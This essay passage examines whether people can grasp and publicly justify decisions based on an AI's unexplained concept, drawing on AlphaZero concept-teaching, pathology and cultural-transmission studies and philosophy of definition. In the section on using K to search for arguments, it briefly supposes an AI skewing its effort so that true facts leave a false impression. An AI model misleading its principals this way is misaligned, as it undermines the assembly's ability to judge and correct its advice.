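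This can't mean that everyone must be able to follow every step. A government may ban a pesticide because of studies that most farmers couldn't read, and Rawls allowed people to appeal to uncontroversial scientific findings. But a farmer who doubts the studies can hire a toxicologist to check them, and already understands why poisoning people is bad. A resident who doubts the AI's classification of Plan A can't hire anyone to check it, and may not see why low K would be bad.

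Philosophers disagree about how much public justification requires. On a demanding view, the people bound by a rule must be able to accept the reasons for it as their own. On a more modest view, they must be able to assess the reasons by standards that everyone shares. The claim that a plan is low in K meets neither requirement. The most permissive view requires only that people can see why something counts as a reason for those who offer it. The claim about K might meet this requirement, because residents can see why Oskar trusts the AI. But philosophers who accept such reasons usually also hold that each person must have a sufficient reason of their own to accept the rule, and a resident who doesn't trust the AI may not have one.

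*Against Public Reason*, Enoch's paper in *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, argues against the whole requirement. His argument from risk also suggests a difficulty for it. Suppose the AI has an excellent record, and it reports that a plan low in K would ruin a small village in forty years. If the assembly ignored the report because other residents couldn't follow the reasons, the village would suffer for the assembly's respect for those residents. The villagers might reasonably prefer a decision they couldn't follow to the ruin of their village.

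In this case, though, everybody understands the danger. The members could defend their decision by publishing the AI's record, which shows that it has usually been right about which plans ruin villages. They would be using K only as a warning sign. Imposing burdens on people for the sake of K itself is much harder to defend, because they could not tell what they were getting in return.

Rejecting Plan A also requires less of people than a rule that no future plan may be low in K. Once the assembly has rejected the plan, residents don't need to understand K to know what to do. Under a lasting rule, planners couldn't tell whether they were complying, and voters couldn't judge whether to repeal it. Legal systems usually try to avoid this by making rules clear enough for people to know in advance what is forbidden.

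The assembly could therefore use the AI's advice to look for a rule stated in ordinary words, such as the one requiring at least two ways to reverse a plan. Such a rule might miss some bad plans K would have identified, but planners could tell whether they were following it, and residents could argue for exceptions.

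## Can people come to grasp an AI's concepts?

People could try to learn K itself instead of settling for a rule in ordinary words. They could easily think they had learned it when they hadn't, so somebody would need to test them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) offers a standard. A weak machine learner improves its predictions by learning from data, and a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches its hypothesis to people in a form that measurably improves their performance. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test for concepts. The machine gives examples and sets quizzes to find gaps in a person's understanding, and researchers then measure how accurately the person predicts the machine's classification of new cases. The assembly's AI has passed this test for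 simple plans and failed it for complicated ones.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best direct test so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

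When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared the line of play it chose with lines it rejected. At each move t, the network represents the position in the chosen line by a list of numbers, zₜ⁺, and the position in a rejected line by another list, zₜ⁻. The researchers searched for a direction v, with most of its entries equal to zero, such that

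v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t.

Each side of the inequality is a position's score along the direction v. If v meets this condition, the chosen line always has at least as much of some quality as the rejected one, and this quality may be part of why AlphaZero chose it. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Other positions that meet the same condition can serve as examples of the concept.

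This method finds many directions, but most are useless for teaching. To filter them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero's network that rarely chose the same move as the finished network in positions where a given concept applied. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. It learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

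A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. The filter is sensible, but it measures how people play rather than what they understand. Grandmasters might know an idea well and avoid it because they think it is bad.

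The four players, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve about four chess puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
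| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but a single puzzle changes the score for a concept by 25 percentage points. The study also had no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the four players may have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero rather than learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They did make the comparison with random positions when they taught the network, but unfortunately could not do so with people.

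The scores may also understate what the players knew. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), mentions players who considered AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

It is less clear that anyone could say what they had learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural bishop move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

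The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. The players wrote down their thoughts about each puzzle, and one explained a particular move very well. But the researchers never gave the players a name for any concept, and they wrote the general descriptions themselves. They describe this concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, which would fit many chess games. They also admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the examples have in common. The player therefore seems to have gained some grasp of a concept that nobody can yet explain in full, like Leibniz's painter.

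Some of the most useful concepts may be the least familiar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strong play.

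### A discovery about tumours

Doctors have learned a new concept from an AI and put it into words. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on images of tumour tissue from 3,652 bowel cancer cases to predict how long patients would survive, without specifying which tissue features to use. Nine facts that doctors already recorded, such as age and how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the network's risk scores.

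To find out what else the first network was responding to, the researchers used a second network to sort small pieces of the images into 200 groups of similar-looking pieces. The proportion of each group in a patient's images explained 73 to 80 per cent of the variation in the first network's predictions. Three pathologists then described the ten most informative groups in their own vocabulary. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. Five people judged whether this feature was present in 200 image pieces, and were right 87 to 95.5 per cent of the time. The three who were not pathologists did about as well as the two who were.

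*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) found that pathologists could also learn to score the feature consistently in a new set of patients, and their scores separated patients at higher and lower risk. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration, as far as the company knows, that medical experts can learn new features of this kind from machine learning. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* later linked contact between tumour and fat cells to high AI risk scores in a study of more than 4,000 patients.

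These doctors can recognise the feature and describe it to a colleague, and they know that it is a bad sign. L'Imperio and colleagues left open why, but many other warning signs in medicine are also unexplained. The assembly is in a worse position because its members don't know what to look for in a complicated plan, whereas anyone can see fat in a picture. The members also can't check whether a feature matters, as the researchers could because they knew which patients had died.

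Even a familiar concept can be hard to recognise in new material. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks can tell a patient's sex from a picture of the back of the eye, while eye doctors can do no better than chance. The doctors understand the difference between male and female, but they don't know how it shows in the picture.

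### Do groups keep what machines discover?

If one member did learn K, the assembly would also want to keep that knowledge after the member was gone. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of people could keep a strategy after the machine that found it was gone. The 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each. People rarely tried it because they tend to avoid losses.

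The researchers set up thirty groups, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen groups contained only people. In the other fifteen, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks, while the people had practised on six. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five earlier players, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then played for themselves.

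Fourteen of the fifteen human groups never found the best strategy. In all fifteen mixed groups, at least one person in the next generation learned it from the machines, and nine groups still had it in the last generation. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players in the later generations of mixed groups also mentioned accepting losses when asked to describe their strategy. Nobody passed the written descriptions on, so players could not have copied this from them.

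Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can have a lasting effect if people would be unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. K meets only the first condition for certain. The strategy in their game can be stated in one sentence of ordinary words, so it was not a concept that only a machine could explain. The players could see who had scored well, and 86.7 per cent of them learned from the highest scorer available, but a fifty-year plan has no score that the next assembly could look up. The machines left after the first generation, so people had to learn the strategy or lose it, but if the AI is always there to classify plans, the assembly's members may never feel the need to learn K.

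Passing on a discovery can also improve it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes five stages between an open problem and a result that has become part of mathematics. Somebody finds a proof, somebody checks it, and somebody explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and use it in their own work. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, textbook writers and others state the result in its natural form and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the slowest, the most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least.

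*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) is more hopeful about AI's contribution, because people working with AI shortened, mapped and explained the Riemann proof within days. But this was mostly work on explanation, and mathematicians still have to decide over the coming years which of the proof's ideas belong in the textbooks.

Tao also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the writing usually shows it, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and the reader knows where to slow down. AI-written proofs can make hard steps look as simple as easy ones. An account of K could similarly seem clear throughout but skim over the part the members needed most. Tao thinks mathematicians should regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. If the assembly took the same view of K, it would treat the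 AI's report on Plan A as an argument that somebody still had to finish.

### Learning K from cases

The assembly could try to learn K, or find a way to benefit from K while depending on it less. The table compares five methods, assuming each works as well as one could reasonably hope.

| Method | Could members classify Plan A themselves? | Could they debate what is wrong with it? |
|---|---|---|
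| Teach K by cases | Yes | Perhaps |
| Define K by its role | No | In part |
| Restate K's consequences in familiar words | Roughly | Yes |
| Use K only to search for arguments | No | Yes |
| Have other AIs explain and apply K | No | Only if the explanations reach them |

Studying cases is the only method that could give the members the AI's own skill. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020) showed that people without medical training could learn to detect certain signs of cancer in breast scans just by judging scans and being told whether they were right. The members could work through hundreds of complicated plans in the same way. Explanations might speed this up, but that can't be assumed. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who taught themselves from examples, people who also received AI-generated explanations, and people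 who received short explanations by experts. Participants practised on electrical circuits and then tried to use the same strategy in two other subjects. The study concluded that the AI's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

A member who learned K only from cases might, like the chess players, be able to classify plans without being able to explain the classifications. The assembly could also mistake luck for learning. If a hundred members guessed every answer on a test of ten yes-or-no questions, about five would get at least eight right and seem to have learned K. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, fewer than one would pass on average.

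A more serious problem is that the AI marks the test. A member who passes has learned to agree with the AI, including about any plans it gets wrong. A member might also agree with the AI on every kind of plan in the test but have learned a slightly different concept, one that gives different answers for a kind of plan nobody thought to include.

### Defining K by what it does

The philosopher David Lewis described in 1970 how to define a new scientific term using only words that people already understand. He later illustrated the method with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, then says what each of them did and when. The guests understand the story even if they don't yet know who X is, because X is whoever did what the detective says X did.

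To apply this to K, the members would first write down everything they accept about it. Apart from "K", they could use only familiar words:

1. Plans have more or less of K.
2. Forty simple plans are high or low in K, as the members and the AI have agreed.
3. If two plans differ only in how many ways there are to reverse them, the one with fewer ways has less K.
4. Towns have more often abandoned plans low in K, at great cost, than plans high in K.

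Call the whole list T(K). The members then replace "K" with a variable throughout, to get T(x), and define K as the one quality that makes the list true:

K = the x such that T(x).

This would give them some real grasp of K. If the AI reported that Plan A was low in K, they could infer that people were more likely to abandon it at great cost, and they could ask for the records behind the fourth statement. They would also know why someone might care about K. But they could not classify Plan A themselves, just as the guests could not pick out X from a photograph.

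The definition fails if more than one quality fits it. Suppose one quality is how easily anybody can reverse a plan, and another is how easily the people it burdens can reverse it. The two might match on all forty simple plans, because in each of them the town that decides also bears the burden. They could differ on Plan A if its reservoir would flood farms across a border. Lewis at first held that a term names nothing if several things fit its definition. If nothing fit perfectly, he allowed the term to name whatever came close enough.

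The members could rule out rival qualities by adding a fifth statement, that K is the quality guiding the AI's classifications, but this would put the AI back into the definition. They can gauge how much they still depend on the AI by checking whether they need this statement. If the first four statements already pick out a single quality, the members know what K is in their own terms, even if they need help to detect it. If they need the fifth, they still rely on the AI for the concept.

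### Putting K's consequences into familiar words

The philosopher Frank Ramsey noticed in 1929 that people can remove a new term from a theory. The assembly could replace its theory of K with the claim that the four statements are true of some quality, and that it should reject any plan low in that quality. The new version implies every conclusion stated in familiar words that the old one did. In principle, the assembly could therefore still say everything it could say before about reservoirs, money or people's homes.

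Members would want to see these conclusions one at a time, such as the rule that every plan needs at least two ways to reverse it. They can debate this rule fully because they understand every word of it. They would then grasp an approximation to K, and the tumour study gives a rough idea of how good it might be. The ten groups of images that pathologists described explained 57 to 61 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and all 200 groups together still left at least a fifth unexplained. If ten rules about plans did equally well, they would be well worth having, but the assembly would still have to decide what to do when the AI's verdict conflicted with them.

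Planners could also exploit the rules. Tao quotes a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. If the rule demands two ways to reverse a plan, somebody will add a second way that costs ten times as much as the plan. The AI might see through this immediately, but the plan would still satisfy the rule. The assembly could amend the rule each time, as legislatures do with tax law, and might learn something about K from every amendment.

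### Using K only to search for arguments

Another option is to let the AI use K freely when it looks for arguments, but to give weight only to arguments that don't mention K. Suppose K leads the AI to examine the contracts for Plan A, and it finds a clause on page 212 that forbids lowering the reservoir for forty years. The members can read the clause, ask a lawyer about it and decide how much it matters. They don't need to know why the AI looked there, just as nobody needs to know why a mathematician tried a particular proof.

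This gives the members no grasp of K, but they need none to judge the argument. For a decision about a single plan, it is probably the safest of the five methods. Its main weakness is that the AI chooses where to look. If the AI spends a month looking for faults in Plan A and an afternoon on Plan B, it may present a list of true and relevant facts that leaves a false impression. The assembly could require equal effort on both plans and ask a second AI to argue for Plan A.

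Sometimes there may also be no argument without K that anyone could read. In 1987 the logician George Boolos published an inference that takes about a page to prove using concepts that involve all sets of numbers. In a standard logic without such concepts, a proof from the same premises to the same conclusion would need more symbols than the observable universe has room for. If the case against Plan A were like this, an assembly that ignored every argument that uses K would never hear the case, and it would choose a bad plan for reasons that everyone understood.

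### Asking other AIs to explain K

The assembly could also use a second AI to find out whether members had failed to learn K or had never been properly taught it, which they couldn't otherwise tell. It would give the second AI only the written description of K and ask it to classify complicated plans. If the second AI did much better than it had without the description, the description must contain useful information, and the members' difficulty would lie in understanding it. If it did no better, the first AI may have explained K badly.

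Schut and colleagues did much the same when they tried each chess concept on an early version of AlphaZero before showing it to grandmasters. But a description can work for machines without making sense to people, as when Gemini took "lack" as a request for short answers. The assembly could reduce this risk by having the second AI rewrite the description for a schoolteacher, who would then try to classify some plans with it. This would again test whether a person can grasp the concept, and the AIs would only have helped to choose how to explain it.

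### Would more time help?

All five methods might work better if people had longer to use them. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needed to work out what to do with the future. People would avoid irreversible steps in the meantime.

Time helps most if the only obstacle is that nobody has explained K yet. Without AI, mathematicians needed well over a century to get from Newton's confused remarks about limits to a clear definition. A long reflection could allow for many failed attempts and for slowly improving a first explanation until it is right. But somebody would have to make those attempts, because a society that only asked the AI for verdicts would know no more about K after three hundred years.

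If the explanation is too long, more time helps only to a limited extent, because people don't live any longer. Someone who reads twenty pages a day, 250 days a year, for forty years gets through 200,000 pages, which is less than the first written account of the Riemann proof. More people could divide up the reading and their successors could continue it, so a community might eventually be able to explain K even though none of its members could. It would be better to find a much shorter explanation, as happened with that proof, but one may not exist, however long people search.

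If K lies beyond human capacity, no amount of time will help people with ordinary brains. Their successors might come to understand K as well as the AI does, perhaps by altering their brains or merging them with machines. But people alive today would be as unable to follow these successors as they are to follow the AI. They might have more reason to trust the successors, who would have started out with human concerns and could say from experience what it is like to live by K.

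Other proposals try to use the results of reflection before anyone has finished reflecting. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. If these imagined people had learned K, the AI could take their view of it into account. But no real person would have learned K, so a member who asked what was wrong with Plan A would be told only that a wiser version of themselves had objected to it. If K were beyond human capacity, the AI would also have to decide how much it could change the imagined people before their wishes no longer indicated what the real people want.

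The Alignment Research Center, which proposed ELK, suggested a more gradual approach in 2021. People today would only choose which possible future people should judge the distant results of an AI's plans, by asking whether those future people were safe, free from manipulation and able to think at leisure. Those people could choose others who had thought for even longer, and so on. Nobody at the start of the chain would need to understand K.

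This is a real advantage, because it is much easier to recognise people who are thinking well than to do all their thinking in advance. But the chain has the same weakness as a chain of deference about a word. The people at the far end can judge plans by K if they have learned it, but if they still ask the AI, then everyone before them has been indirectly relying on the AI too. The people in the middle may also struggle to tell whether their successors have learned something or been manipulated, since a generation that had given up its old concerns for the sake of K could look much the same in either case.

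Meanwhile, the assembly has to vote this year. It could choose a smaller reservoir that a later assembly could still enlarge or remove, and ask people to keep studying K. It is hard to say how long they should continue. Learning K would show that it was possible, but if nobody has learned it after eighty years, the explanation may be very long, people may be unable to understand it, or the next attempt may succeed. An assembly that plans to wait until people understand K should therefore decide in advance when it will stop waiting.
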